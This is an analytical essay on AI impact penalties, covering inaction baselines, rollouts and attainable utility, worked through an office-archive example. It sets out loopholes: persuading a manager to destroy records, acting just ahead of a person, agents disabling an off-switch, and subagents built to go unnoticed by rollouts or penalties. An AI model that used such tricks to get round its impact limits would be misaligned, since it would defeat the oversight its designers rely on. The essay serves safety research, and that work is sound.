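The identity uses signed differences, so a gain can offset an earlier loss. The penalties researchers use don't allow this. If the penalty counts only losses, the AI that gets the contract cancelled is still penalized 0.729 for its message, and the cancellation doesn't reduce that penalty. If the penalty counts gains as well, the AI is penalized 0.729 for the message and another 1 for saving the records.

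This error is on the safe side for preventing the loophole, because dropping the gains removes only terms that would have reduced the total penalty. The discounted penalties therefore always add up to at least the loss that the AI caused. The same is true when gains are penalized too.

The drawback is that the AI has no reason to repair the delayed effects of its earlier actions, as with the open front door that Lindner and colleagues describe. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) makes a similar point about any task that requires an action with a delayed side effect, and recommends the initial inaction baseline instead.

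Lindner and colleagues also object to simulating inaction after the AI's action. If an agent jumps, the rollout has it do nothing after leaving the ground, so it cannot prepare its landing and is penalised for a fall it never intended to take. They suggest simulating a different behaviour, such as the agent's current policy. With signed differences, a safe landing would cancel the penalty for the fall, so the excess penalty arises partly because later actions cannot reduce the total.

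*Low impact agency* (2023) considers letting the agent commit to a plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing the whole plan with idling over the same period. The agent could then evaluate the jump and the landing together. But within that period the comparison is the initial inaction baseline on a smaller scale, so the agent again has an incentive to offset its effects, and effects that appear after the period go unpenalized.

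### What the identity assumes

If the rollouts are exact and have no time limit, the AI is penalized in full for every loss in V that results from its influence on someone, even if the loss depends on that person's decision. This conclusion depends on conditions beyond the algebra, though, and some of them are hard to meet when people are involved.

- **The simulation has to be right about the manager.** It must predict what he does after reading the message and what he would have done without it.
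- **The rollouts must run long enough.** In the archive, a pair of rollouts that stops at step 3 shows no difference at all.
- **The state must include everything that shapes the future**, including what the manager has read and decided. If it described only the shelves, the actual state after the message would look the same as the baseline, and so would the two rollouts.
- **V must cover the thing that is lost.** A measure of the records doesn't charge the AI for changing the manager's opinion, only for what happens to the records as a result.
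- **The discount factor must be below 1 and V must stay within fixed limits**, or the sums may not settle on a finite value. A recent restatement of the lemma, in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025), sets the same conditions.

The identity also leaves out the effects of the AI's presence, because it compares the actual history with one in which the AI was installed at step 0 and then stayed idle. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. If the manager clears out the archive because he assumes that an office with an AI no longer needs paper, the records are lost in both histories and the AI incurs no penalty for the loss.

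### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues introduced rollouts because of a delayed effect that involved the agent's own later behaviour. Suppose the agent will be off for good unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps, and the only other goal in the penalty is to stay on. The attainable utility penalty compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step. But attainable utility assumes that the agent pursues the goal as well as it can from the next step on. After one idle step, the agent still has time to disable the switch, so it would stay on in both cases.

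They calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 in their experiments. The effect enters the comparison through the manager's commitment in the archive example, and through the agent's own opportunity to act a step later in this one. Rollouts deal with both because they keep the agent idle until the consequence arrives. Turner gives the same example and remedy in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

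The experiments used five gridworlds, each with one side effect for the agent to avoid. Offset is the world with the rescued vase and Interference is the one with the pallet, and the choice of baseline decided the result in both. In Options, the agent can permanently wedge a crate into a corner, and in Damage it can bump into the pacing human. In Correction, it can disable the off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.

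The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect. The attainable utility penalties used 30 randomly generated goals. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and ran their rollouts up to step 9. The exceptions were an ordinary agent with no penalty and a "model-free" version, which learned by trial and error and compared each action with a single noop.

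Correction differs from the other four because the agent cannot both accept shutdown and reach its goal. To pass, it has to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

| Agent | Baseline | Rollouts | Changes penalized | Correction | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Gains and losses | pass | None |
| Attainable utility | Initial inaction | Yes | Gains and losses | pass | Offset |
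| Attainable utility, model-free | Stepwise inaction | No | Gains and losses | fail | None |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | From the actual state only | Gains and losses | fail | Interference |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Losses only | fail | None |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Yes | Losses only | fail | Offset |
| No penalty | None | No | None | fail | Options, Damage |

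The model-free agent shows most clearly what rollouts add, because it passed the other four environments and failed only the one with a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues say the starting-state agent failed for the same reason. That agent did simulate the future after its action, but it compared that future with the starting state, in which it was still on and could still disable the switch.

Both of these agents left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1. But at such a weight, the agent never completes a task by reaching the goal cell. Reaching it ends the episode, which leaves the agent unable to achieve any of the 30 other goals, and the resulting penalty exceeds the reward of 1.

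Two more agents used rollouts and still failed because their penalties counted only losses, and staying on is a gain compared with being shut down. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar split with the initial inaction baseline. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. This choice matters less in the archive, because destroying the records is a loss under either rule.

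Krakovna and colleagues have no off-switch result for their own stepwise method. Their recursion assumes a deterministic world, and they report that the off-switch environment isn't deterministic. Their stepwise agents did well in Box, Vase and Sushi with both relative reachability and attainable utility, but agents in those environments gain nothing by causing harm that shows only later.

Correction is therefore the main experimental evidence that rollouts work, but it is an easy case because the delayed effect came from a fixed timer two steps away, and the agents that ran rollouts had an exact model of it. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length did not affect their results as long as the rollout covered the relevant events.

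## Where rollouts miss effects that pass through people

The off-switch timer always runs out after two steps, so a designer can simulate it exactly. A manager is harder to simulate because he may ignore the AI's message, act on it much later or change his mind. The archive example shows what happens to the penalty when a simulation mispredicts what a person will do, stops too early or adds up his actions in a misleading way. The discount factor γ remains 0.9 throughout. With exact rollouts, the penalty is 0.729 for sending the message and 1 for destroying the records directly.

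### When the simulation misjudges the manager

Suppose the manager follows the AI's advice with probability 0.6. The rollout value averages over the possible futures, so the correct penalty for the message is 0.6 × 0.729, or 0.437. If the simulation uses a probability of 0.1 instead, the penalty is only 0.073.

Later steps don't correct this error, because the manager's signature then appears in both the actual state and the baseline. The AI's penalty depends on the response simulated when it sent the message, not on what the manager actually does.

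The error matters most when the AI learns its reward from experience but calculates its penalty with a simulator. Freeing the floor gives a reward of 10, or 7.29 after three steps of discounting, so advice that works 60% of the time brings 4.37 on average. With the correct penalty, sending the message stops being worthwhile when the penalty weight β reaches 10. With the mistaken penalty, it stays worthwhile up to a β of 60. Between those values, the AI gains nothing by destroying the records itself but still gains by persuading the manager. If it used the same mistaken simulation to predict its reward, it would underestimate the reward and the penalty by the same factor, and the limit would return to 10.

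The simulation also has to predict what the manager would have done without the message. If p₁ is the probability that he destroys the records after reading it and p₀ the probability that he would have done so anyway, on the same date, the penalty is

(p₁ − p₀) × 0.729

An AI can therefore escape the penalty if the simulation underestimates the AI's influence or overestimates how likely the manager was to act anyway.

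### How far AI changes what people do

Randomized experiments can estimate a difference like p₁ − p₀, at least on average, by giving one group a conversation with an AI, giving another group something else, and comparing what the two groups do. Two recent sets of experiments measured real or seemingly real actions as well as opinions. Neither set tested an impact penalty or checked whether a simulator could have predicted the results.

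Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Another group talked to the same model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone could take some action, in several cases by giving up part of a bonus payment. The participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

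The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Action | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Ask for financial advice | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Invest a bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Ask for health advice | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

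Only the differences for petitions and investments were statistically significant. For the AI told to manipulate, the odds of signing were 1.34 times those in the card group, and the odds of investing were 1.52 times those in the card group. The investment result is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because participants invested the bonus in the strategy they finally chose, which may not have been the one the AI recommended.

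If a message raised the manager's chance of signing by the 6.7 percentage points seen for petitions, the correct penalty would be about 0.049. Even with roughly 1,200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11 points, so the penalty could be from 0.02 to 0.08. These figures are also averages over many people, while the simulator has to predict one manager. The comparison with cards leaves out part of the influence, because the cards were persuasive too and the stepwise baseline compares the message with silence.

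Other results suggest that people's responses would be hard to simulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative technique with instructions to use them and 8.8% without, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people signed. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor way to estimate the manager's response. In the finance experiments, the AI told to manipulate won over 65% of those who had started on the other side, compared with 35% for the cards, but requests for advice rose by less than 3 points. An accurate forecast of the manager's opinion may therefore be of little use in predicting whether he will sign anything.

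Results also varied by country and subject. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health, the AI told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen the preference people already had. A model of human behaviour fitted to one country or subject could therefore be badly wrong in another, even about the direction of the effect.

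The other experiments found larger effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Their control was a chat with an AI about a neutral subject, which is closer to a noop than a set of persuasive cards is. In three of the four experiments, AI systems or human persuaders tried to change people's views on UK policies. AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

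In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control, while professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that AI can change what people do with real money, but the sums were small, and a manager deciding about a company archive has far more at stake.

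The AI's effect on opinions depended on the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers held a version of the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A simulator would need to account for the length and speed of messages as well as their content.

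It would also need to predict how long the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision. So a manager who reads the AI's message but can't act on it for months may never sign. If he signs the same afternoon, the contract remains in force even if his opinion later fades. A simulation that lets every effect fade at the same rate would underestimate the penalty for influences that lead to a commitment.

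### Harm that comes late

Even with a perfect simulation of the manager, distant harm would add little to the penalty. If the movers destroy the records 20 steps after he signs, the penalty for the message is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

This causes no trouble if the AI's reward arrives equally late and has the same discount factor. But suppose the disposal firm takes the records to a warehouse at step 4 and destroys them only at step 21. The AI gets its reward at step 4, when the floor is free, so sending the message is worth 7.29 − 0.12β. This is positive for any β below about 60, whereas a β of 10 is enough to stop the AI from destroying the records itself.

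Cutting the rollouts short makes this worse. Krakovna and colleagues define the rollout value with no last step, but anyone simulating an office full of people has to stop somewhere. If the rollouts end after 15 steps, the records are still in the warehouse in one and on the shelves in the other. A measure that only checks whether the records exist shows no difference, so no value of β can protect them. A measure of what the AI could still achieve might register the loss early, but only if the AI could no longer get the contract cancelled by the time the rollouts end.

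Raising γ to 0.99 would lift the penalty for the late destruction to about 0.82, but the simulation would have to run much longer. Covering 95% of the weight in the average takes about 30 steps at 0.9 and about 300 at 0.99. Forecasts of the manager's behaviour presumably get worse over such a period, so raising γ reduces the error from discounting but increases the error in prediction.

### Temporary gains that hide a loss

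Krakovna and colleagues also average a quantity over the whole rollout before comparing it with the baseline, so a gain at one time can cancel a loss at another, and the penalty can miss both.

Let V count the complete sets of records in the building. On the AI's advice, the manager hires a firm that makes a second set at once, keeps both sets for seven steps and then destroys everything. V is 2 for seven steps and 0 from then on, which gives a rollout value of

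2 × (1 − 0.9⁷) = 1.043

The baseline keeps its single set forever and has a rollout value of 1. The average is higher than this, so a penalty that counts only decreases is zero, even though every record is permanently gone. Counting increases as well hardly helps, since the difference is only 0.043.

The identity from the previous section still holds, but it adds up differences in the discounted average. By that average, seven steps with a spare copy are slightly better than keeping one set forever, though few people who wanted an archive would agree.

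Comparing the two rollouts moment by moment removes the problem. The designer takes the loss at each step first and averages afterwards:

(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · max(V(s′ₖ) − V(sₖ), 0)

Here s′ₖ and sₖ are the states after k idle steps from the baseline and from the actual state. The seven steps with two sets contribute nothing, and the later steps contribute 0.9⁷, so the penalty is 0.478. Krakovna and colleagues already compare rollouts in this way for a simpler measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The moment-by-moment comparison takes more computation because it needs a separate result for each pair of states, whereas a rollout value belongs to a single state, so software can store and reuse it.

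Undiscounted relative reachability is less exposed to this failure in a deterministic world, where each state is either reachable or not, so V cannot exceed 1. If the baseline value is already at this maximum throughout, no temporary gain can hide the loss. The failure becomes possible when the baseline value has room to rise, as it does with discounted reachability or with scores on other goals.

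Moment-by-moment comparison is also sensitive to chance. Two simulations of the same office will diverge for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as someone missing a train in one of them. Lindner and colleagues warn that in surroundings this sensitive, almost any action makes the actual state look very different from the baseline, so no β works well. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single courses of events, but knew of no method that did this. For the archive, the designer could average V over the possible futures at each step, take the loss at that step, and only then average over time. That would remove much of the noise without letting the temporary copies cancel the loss.

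### Acting just ahead of a person

Once the manager has signed, the movers are due at step 4. At step 2 the AI sends its own machines, and the records are gone by step 3. The rollout value of the actual state is 0. In the baseline the records survive one more step, so the baseline's value is 0.1, and the AI's penalty for shredding them is also 0.1. If no one else had planned to destroy them, the penalty would be 1.

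Rollouts reduce the penalty for finishing one step early from 1 to 0.1. With rollouts, the penalty is 0.19 for finishing two steps early and 0.271 for three.

So low a penalty can be defended, since the AI has only brought forward a loss that was going to happen anyway. If the AI caused the contract and was penalized 0.729 for its message, the two penalties together account for the loss. But if the simulation underestimated the AI's influence and the penalty for the message was only 0.073, the total is 0.173, even though the AI first arranged for the records to be destroyed and then shredded them itself.

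The low penalty also assumes that the manager won't change his mind. If there is a 30% chance that he will cancel at the last moment, the correct penalty for shredding one step early is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37, because the AI has removed that chance. If the simulation predicts that he is about to clear the archive when he has no such plan, the AI can destroy it and incur only a tenth of the correct penalty.

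A designer therefore can't make the penalty safe by always erring in the same direction. Overestimating how readily the manager destroys records raises the penalty for persuading him, but it lowers the penalty for acting before he does. The designer could assume a compliant manager in the rollout from the actual state and a stubborn one in the rollout from the baseline. That errs on the safe side in both cases, but it also penalizes a noop, because the same state then has two different forecasts.

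### When doing nothing means a crash

The driving problem is similar, except that the harm in the baseline never happens. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. The driver keeps steering, so the crash happens only in the rollouts, but it distorts the penalty in two ways.

The penalty for ordinary steering is too high. Suppose the driver turns left to follow a bend. In the rollout from the actual state, the wheel stays turned and the car hits a parked van a few steps later. In the baseline, the car goes straight into a ditch. The driver is penalized for hitting the van, although in reality the next turn of the wheel avoids it.

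The penalty for real harm is too small. If the driver spills a cup of coffee that the simulated crash would have spilled three steps later, the penalty is 0.271 instead of 1. If the crash comes at the next step, there is no penalty.

An office AI is in the same position wherever people depend on it to keep working. Suppose it also renews the lease on the archive room, and the landlord will clear the room at step 5 if the AI stops renewing it. The records are now lost at step 5 in the baseline rollout and at step 4 in the rollout after the message. The penalty for persuading the manager falls from 0.729 to 0.073, even though the AI always renews the lease and so the landlord never clears the room.

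A designer could replace the noop with a safer default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this but say such a default may be hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that writing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always possible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an unsolved problem. A different default also doesn't settle how others respond when the AI departs from it. In *(In)action rollouts*, a post about an agent and its subagent, replacing inaction with another default policy restrains the subagent only until it becomes clear that the main agent isn't following that policy.

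### Rolling out the AI's current policy

Lindner and colleagues propose changing only one of the two rollouts. The AI would still do nothing in the baseline rollout, but it would follow its current policy in the rollout after its action. The jumping agent would land and the driver would keep steering, so neither would be penalized for an accident that was never going to happen. But the baseline would still include the harm that an idle AI would cause, so the penalties for the coffee and the lease would remain too small.

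The baseline has to keep the AI idle, because using the current policy in both rollouts would almost remove the penalty. Suppose the AI's policy is to write to the manager whenever it hasn't yet done so. If it skips step 0, it writes at step 1, and the records disappear one step later. The penalty for writing at step 0 would then be 0.073, because the two rollouts differ only by that delay.

Keeping it idle in one rollout and active in the other leads to repeated penalties. The hesitant manager, who cancels the contract unless the AI writes again at step 3, shows how this happens. With ordinary rollouts, the AI pays 1 for the second message and nothing else. With its current policy in the rollout after each action, every comparison sets a future with the second message against one without it:

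| Step | What the AI does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the first message | 0.729 |
| 1 | Nothing | 0.81 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.9 |
| 3 | Sends the second message | 1 |

The penalties add up to 3.44 for a single loss, and half of them apply to steps when the AI did nothing, so this version lacks both advantages of the stepwise baseline. The AI could also lower its total penalty by hurrying the manager, because it is penalized on fewer steps when the loss happens sooner.

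The proposal also has practical drawbacks. Policy rollouts need a model of everything the AI might do and how people would respond, while inaction rollouts need a model of what happens when the AI is idle. The penalty also changes as the AI learns, because it depends on the AI's policy, which the penalty in turn shapes. If the current policy includes getting the contract cancelled at step 3, the records survive in the rollout and the first message incurs no penalty. If the AI then learns a different policy before step 3 and leaves the contract in place, both rollouts from that point on include the movers, so the AI is never penalized for the loss of the records.

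## Delegating to a subagent or a person

Once the manager has signed, the AI never has to act again. The same is true once it has built a machine and switched it on. Stuart Armstrong studied the second case in a series of forum posts, asking whether an AI under an impact penalty could build a subagent (a separate agent that acts without further instruction) and leave the rest of the job to it. He collected his results in 2020 in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which uses a gridworld with two buttons.

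### The blue button and the red button

The AI is a robot that moves one square at a time and can handle anything in the eight squares around it. Three parts lie just to its west, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities. The AI receives a task reward of 1 the first time a robot steps on the blue button.

The red button serves only to define the penalty, which is an attainable utility penalty with a single extra goal. That goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. The AI starts eight moves away, so the most it could score on the red goal is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ is 0.9. The penalty depends on changes in this maximum. If the AI walked to within two squares of the red button, the maximum would rise to 0.81, and the AI would be penalized for the increase even if it had no use for the button.

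Under the stepwise baseline, an AI that does nothing is always in its own baseline state. After building the subagent, it can therefore idle forever without penalty while the subagent goes to the blue button. Only the steps up to and including the subagent's creation can carry a penalty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that the only restriction on the subagent is then that it must leave the AI able to do nothing. This assumes a deterministic world. Where chance plays a part, the AI's actual state can differ from its baseline state even while it idles.

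Armstrong arranges those steps so that the red score never changes. The AI assembles the second robot next to itself, leaving the robot's legs until last. During assembly, the AI's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, attaches the legs, and switches it on. The subagent gets no head start, so walking remains the AI's best plan for the red goal, and the creation step carries no penalty either.

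A two-turn delay wouldn't be enough in every layout, because a free subagent might later block the AI's way to the red button. Armstrong's general version makes the subagent's behaviour depend on the AI's. If the AI set out for the red button, the subagent would help or hinder it just enough to keep the red score unchanged. But the AI never sets out, so the subagent never has to do this.

### Rollouts and the conditional subagent

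In her comments under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna treated the subagent as another delayed effect. A rollout from the state after the subagent is created includes whatever it does while the AI idles. If the subagent steps on the red button in that simulated future, and the red goal counts a press by anyone, the AI is penalized for creating it. In the version she was discussing, only a press by the AI itself counted, and the subagent never went to the red button anyway, so rollouts showed no change.

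Armstrong answered that a subagent could get around rollouts as well. His argument allows the rollouts to simulate some default policy other than inaction. The subagent's program then has two branches:

- As long as the AI follows the default policy, preserve the AI's ability to reach the red button, and otherwise act freely.
- As soon as the AI departs from the default policy, act without any restriction.

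Both rollouts simulate an AI that follows the default policy, so the subagent keeps the red score unchanged in both. In reality the AI departs from that policy by idling, and the subagent is free from then on.

In the archive example, suppose that at step 0 the AI switches on a shredding machine instead of writing to the manager. The default policy in the rollouts is to ring a bell at every step. If the machine detects the bell at step 1, it never destroys the records; otherwise, it destroys them at step 4. In the rollout after the AI's action, the bell rings and the records survive. They also survive in the baseline's rollout, because nobody has switched the machine on, so the penalty is 0. At step 1 the AI stays silent. The stepwise baseline replaces this action with a noop, which is also silent, so the penalty is again 0, and it stays at 0 afterwards. The machine destroys the records at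 step 4, causing the same discounted loss of 0.656 as when the manager had them destroyed, without any penalty to the AI.

The accounting identity fails here because it requires the baseline step and the rollouts to use the same default behaviour. All of the missing loss arises at step 1, where the penalty never compares the future after silence with the future after a ring of the bell. The rollout value is 0.19 after silence and 1 after a ring. Multiplying the difference, 0.81, by 0.9² gives the missing loss of 0.656.

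If the rollouts simulate idling instead, the trick stops working. The machine detects no bell in the simulation, the records are gone by step 4, and the AI incurs a penalty of 0.729 for switching the machine on. Armstrong accepts this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. If the rollouts simulate inaction and the AI really does stay inactive, the subagent cannot distinguish the simulation from reality.

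In an earlier draft of his argument, the AI released the subagent with a harmless movement, such as spinning on the spot. A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that the spin would incur a penalty, because the subagent roams widely in the rollout after the spin but not in the rollout after a noop. The hesitant manager's second message incurred the full penalty for the same reason.

### The state of the world and the AI's own options

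Armstrong observed that with inaction in both places, the stepwise baseline nearly becomes an initial inaction baseline that starts when the AI creates the subagent. How well this restrains the subagent depends on the deviation measure.

Some measures describe the world without reference to the AI. One is the early proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions" after the huge number of variables it would compare. If a subagent empties the archive, such a measure gives the same result as if the AI had removed the records itself. Attainable utility and relative reachability, which Armstrong calls indexical, instead measure what this particular AI could do or reach. A subagent can change a great deal, including its own power, without changing the AI's options.

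His gridworld shows how this happens under the initial inaction baseline, when the penalty counts only gains. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one. To avoid any penalty, the AI has to take a winding corridor for 28 turns, which reduces the discounted reward to 0.052. A subagent can take the short route in nine turns, for a reward of 0.387. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns and carries no penalty of its own. When the subagent is directly above the red button, it could press the button in one move, but the penalty depends only on what the AI itself could do, and the AI is still eight moves away.

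Armstrong doubts that anyone could properly define the obvious repair, which is to add the subagent's options to the penalty. A designer would first need a way to tell what counts as a subagent. If the AI sent a boulder rolling along the same route, it would make no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. A robot with a fixed program is hard to distinguish from the boulder in this respect.

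The subagent still faces some restriction. If its route crossed the red button, the AI could achieve the red goal by waiting, so the AI's red score would rise and the AI would be penalized. The penalty was meant to restrict what the AI is able to do, but now it only restricts what the subagent does. An earlier example of Armstrong's, posted as *Appendix*, shows the difference. In it, a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so a penalty on the red score is supposed to stop the AI from gaining the power to teleport. The subagent gains that power, teleports to the blue button and leaves the red one alone.

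Penalties for losing options work better. Suppose the second robot has no legs and the AI has to hand over its own. The AI then can't reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys orders, since it could then order the subagent onto the red button. But then the AI has kept the ability that the penalty was meant to protect.

Armstrong's summary table gives the answers for all these cases. "Neutralised" means that a subagent removes the restriction the penalty was supposed to impose.

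| What the penalty measures | Neutralised under stepwise inaction? | Neutralised under initial inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | Yes | No |
| The AI's own options, counting losses | Yes | No |
| The AI's own options, counting gains | Yes | Mostly |

He also says that, under initial inaction, an AI penalised by twenty billion questions or relative reachability could build a subagent, but the penalty would still work. Under attainable utility, he says, the AI could "probably" build one, and this would "mostly" neutralise the penalty. Krakovna had expected attainable utility to avoid the problem under this baseline, as relative reachability does. The winding corridor is a good counterexample to that expectation, at least for penalties that count gains.

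The three "Yes" answers need more qualification. They are correct for a one-step comparison, which misses every delayed effect anyway, and they can be correct for rollouts whose default policy differs from the baseline's. With exact inaction rollouts, the last column is the better guide, and a penalty on the loss of the records applies whether a machine or the AI destroys them. Armstrong's result about power still holds, so an AI whose penalty limits only its own power can create something more powerful than itself. In his extreme case, the AI is sealed inside its own subagent, which must obey it in certain circumstances, but those circumstances never arise and the AI never gives an order.

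### When delegation is the cheapest plan

Krakovna thought that the designer could limit the damage by choosing the extra goals well. An AI avoids the penalty only if its subagent achieves none of them. The designer could therefore include a goal that every state satisfies except the one just before the AI creates the subagent. If the AI idles without creating a subagent, the world stays in that state and the goal is not achieved. A subagent that does anything will move the world to another state, which achieves the goal, so the AI is penalized for creating it.

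Armstrong, commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objected that this would require a general way of identifying subagents, a problem he suspects nobody can solve. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to recognise the starting state. She seems right about the gridworld, where nothing moves unless a robot moves it. But her goal wouldn't work in the archive example, because people in an office go in and out whether or not the AI sends its message. The world leaves the starting state in both rollouts, so the goal can't distinguish between them.

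Armstrong also argued that penalizing the creation of a subagent may not stop the AI from building one, because the AI compares that penalty with the penalties for other ways of doing the task. The AI incurs no further penalty after the creation step, and a subagent can control its effects on the measured goals much more finely than is possible with an ordinary action. Building one may therefore carry a lower penalty than almost any other useful plan. Doing nothing would carry an even lower penalty, but a designer who wants the task done will adjust the reward or the penalty until the AI acts.

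Suppose that doing a job directly carries a penalty of 0.4 at each of 20 steps, while building a subagent to do it carries a single penalty of 3. The total weighted penalty is then 8β for the direct plan and 3β for the subagent. If the two plans earn the same reward, raising β widens the gap between them until the AI gives up the job altogether.

Krakovna agreed that the designer has to compare the plans, and she explained why the direct one might incur such a large penalty. On a winding road, rollouts repeatedly penalize a driver for turning the wheel, so handing the wheel to a subagent could incur a smaller penalty. Neither proved that delegation usually reduces the penalty. In the archive example, the agent gains nothing by delegating if the rollouts are exact and the discount factors match. Armstrong's argument shows that a penalty on delegation has to be judged against the alternatives,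 and it is strongest when the direct plan is penalized for harm that would never happen.

### How far a persuaded person resembles a subagent

An AI can use a subagent to get around a limit on its power only if it gives up some control over the subagent. Suppose the subagent stood above the red button and obeyed a shout of "go south!" The AI could then have the button pressed in one turn, so its red score would jump from 0.43 to 0.9 and it would be penalized for the increase. The score would not change if the subagent ignored the shout.

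People already act outside the AI's control, so nobody has to engineer this condition. Suppose the company is about to decide who gets authority over a second archive in another building. It will follow the AI's recommendation, and if the AI says nothing, nobody gets the authority. One of the goals in the AI's penalty is to empty that archive. Discounting aside, the AI's score on this goal depends on whom it recommends:

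| Who gets the authority | AI's score on the goal |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The AI | 1 |
| A manager who would agree to half of the AI's requests | 0.5 |
| A manager who takes no advice from the AI and leaves the archive alone | 0 |
| A manager who will empty the archive anyway | 1 |

The fourth row is the human version of Armstrong's result. The manager can now empty the archive whenever he likes, and the AI isn't penalized for giving him that power. If he intends to empty it, the AI can achieve the goal by waiting, and an accurate simulation would include this. So the penalty covers what the manager later does, if one of the goals measures it, but not the power he has gained.

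The resemblance between a person and a subagent is weaker when the AI has to program its delegate. Armstrong's conditional subagent has to monitor the AI and switch between two kinds of behaviour depending on what the AI does. An AI could program a machine to do this, but it couldn't program a manager, who may change his mind.

His preferences can also change, whereas the subagent keeps the program it was given. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that existing alignment methods wrongly treat people's preferences as static, and so may reward AI systems for influencing users in ways the users don't want. The same assumption would distort a rollout, because only new facts could change the decision of a simulated manager with fixed preferences. A message that worked by changing what he cared about would seem to have no effect, so the AI's penalty for sending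 it would be too small.

Contracts and promises make a person act more like a machine, and they can include conditions. If the manager tells the disposal firm to go ahead unless the AI objects, the firm is much like a subagent that would step aside if the AI headed for the red button. With inaction rollouts, the penalty is still 0.729 because the simulated AI never objects.

A persuaded manager is also harder to detect than a new robot, because he is in the office in the baseline too. A designer can't simply penalize the AI for every capable agent that acts outside its control. In the comments under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a reader considered removing the comparison with inaction from the attainable utility penalty. This might restrain subagents, but the reader thought it would also give the AI a reason to stop any human from becoming too good at achieving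 the goals in the penalty.

The reader concluded that the loophole exists because the formula doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. Telling them apart would involve questions of responsibility. In the reader's example, a couple's son, Carl, breaks a vase, and who is to blame depends on many things, including Carl's age. Another commenter called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement. That is reasonable if the aim is only to keep the records safe, because a rollout can detect their loss regardless of who is at fault. It is less convincing if the designer also wants to leave the manager free to clear out his own archive.

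### Gaining by giving up options early

Armstrong regards the subagent problem as one case of a wider fault. When a penalty depends on what the AI could do in the future, the AI can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. This makes the AI dynamically inconsistent, meaning its preferences now differ from those it will have later. The AI will give up reward to restrict its later self, and the conflict could also let its surroundings drain reward from it with nothing in return.

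In Armstrong's example, a robot again earns a reward for reaching a blue button and has a penalty based on a red one. It starts seven steps from the red button. If standing on the red button is worth p, a move that changes the distance from n steps to m carries a penalty of

p · |γⁿ − γᵐ|

While the robot moves only toward the red button, or only away from it, the terms for neighbouring steps cancel, so the total depends only on where that stretch begins and ends. The robot can take a short route that passes within three steps of the button, or a long one that goes as far as 30 steps away. Both routes end seven steps from the button.

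Armstrong then adds a third option, in which the robot blocks itself from moving south for more than 30 turns before setting out. Blocking itself takes no time. The robot needs to go south to reach the red button but not the blue one, so the block lowers its red score at once, for a single penalty, and the walk to the blue button no longer changes that score. The figures below are for a γ of 0.9, a blue reward of 3, a red reward of 1 and a block of 31 turns, with no extra weight on the penalty.

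| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, 8 steps | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Long route, 46 steps | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.85 |
| Block south, then take the short route | 1.29 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

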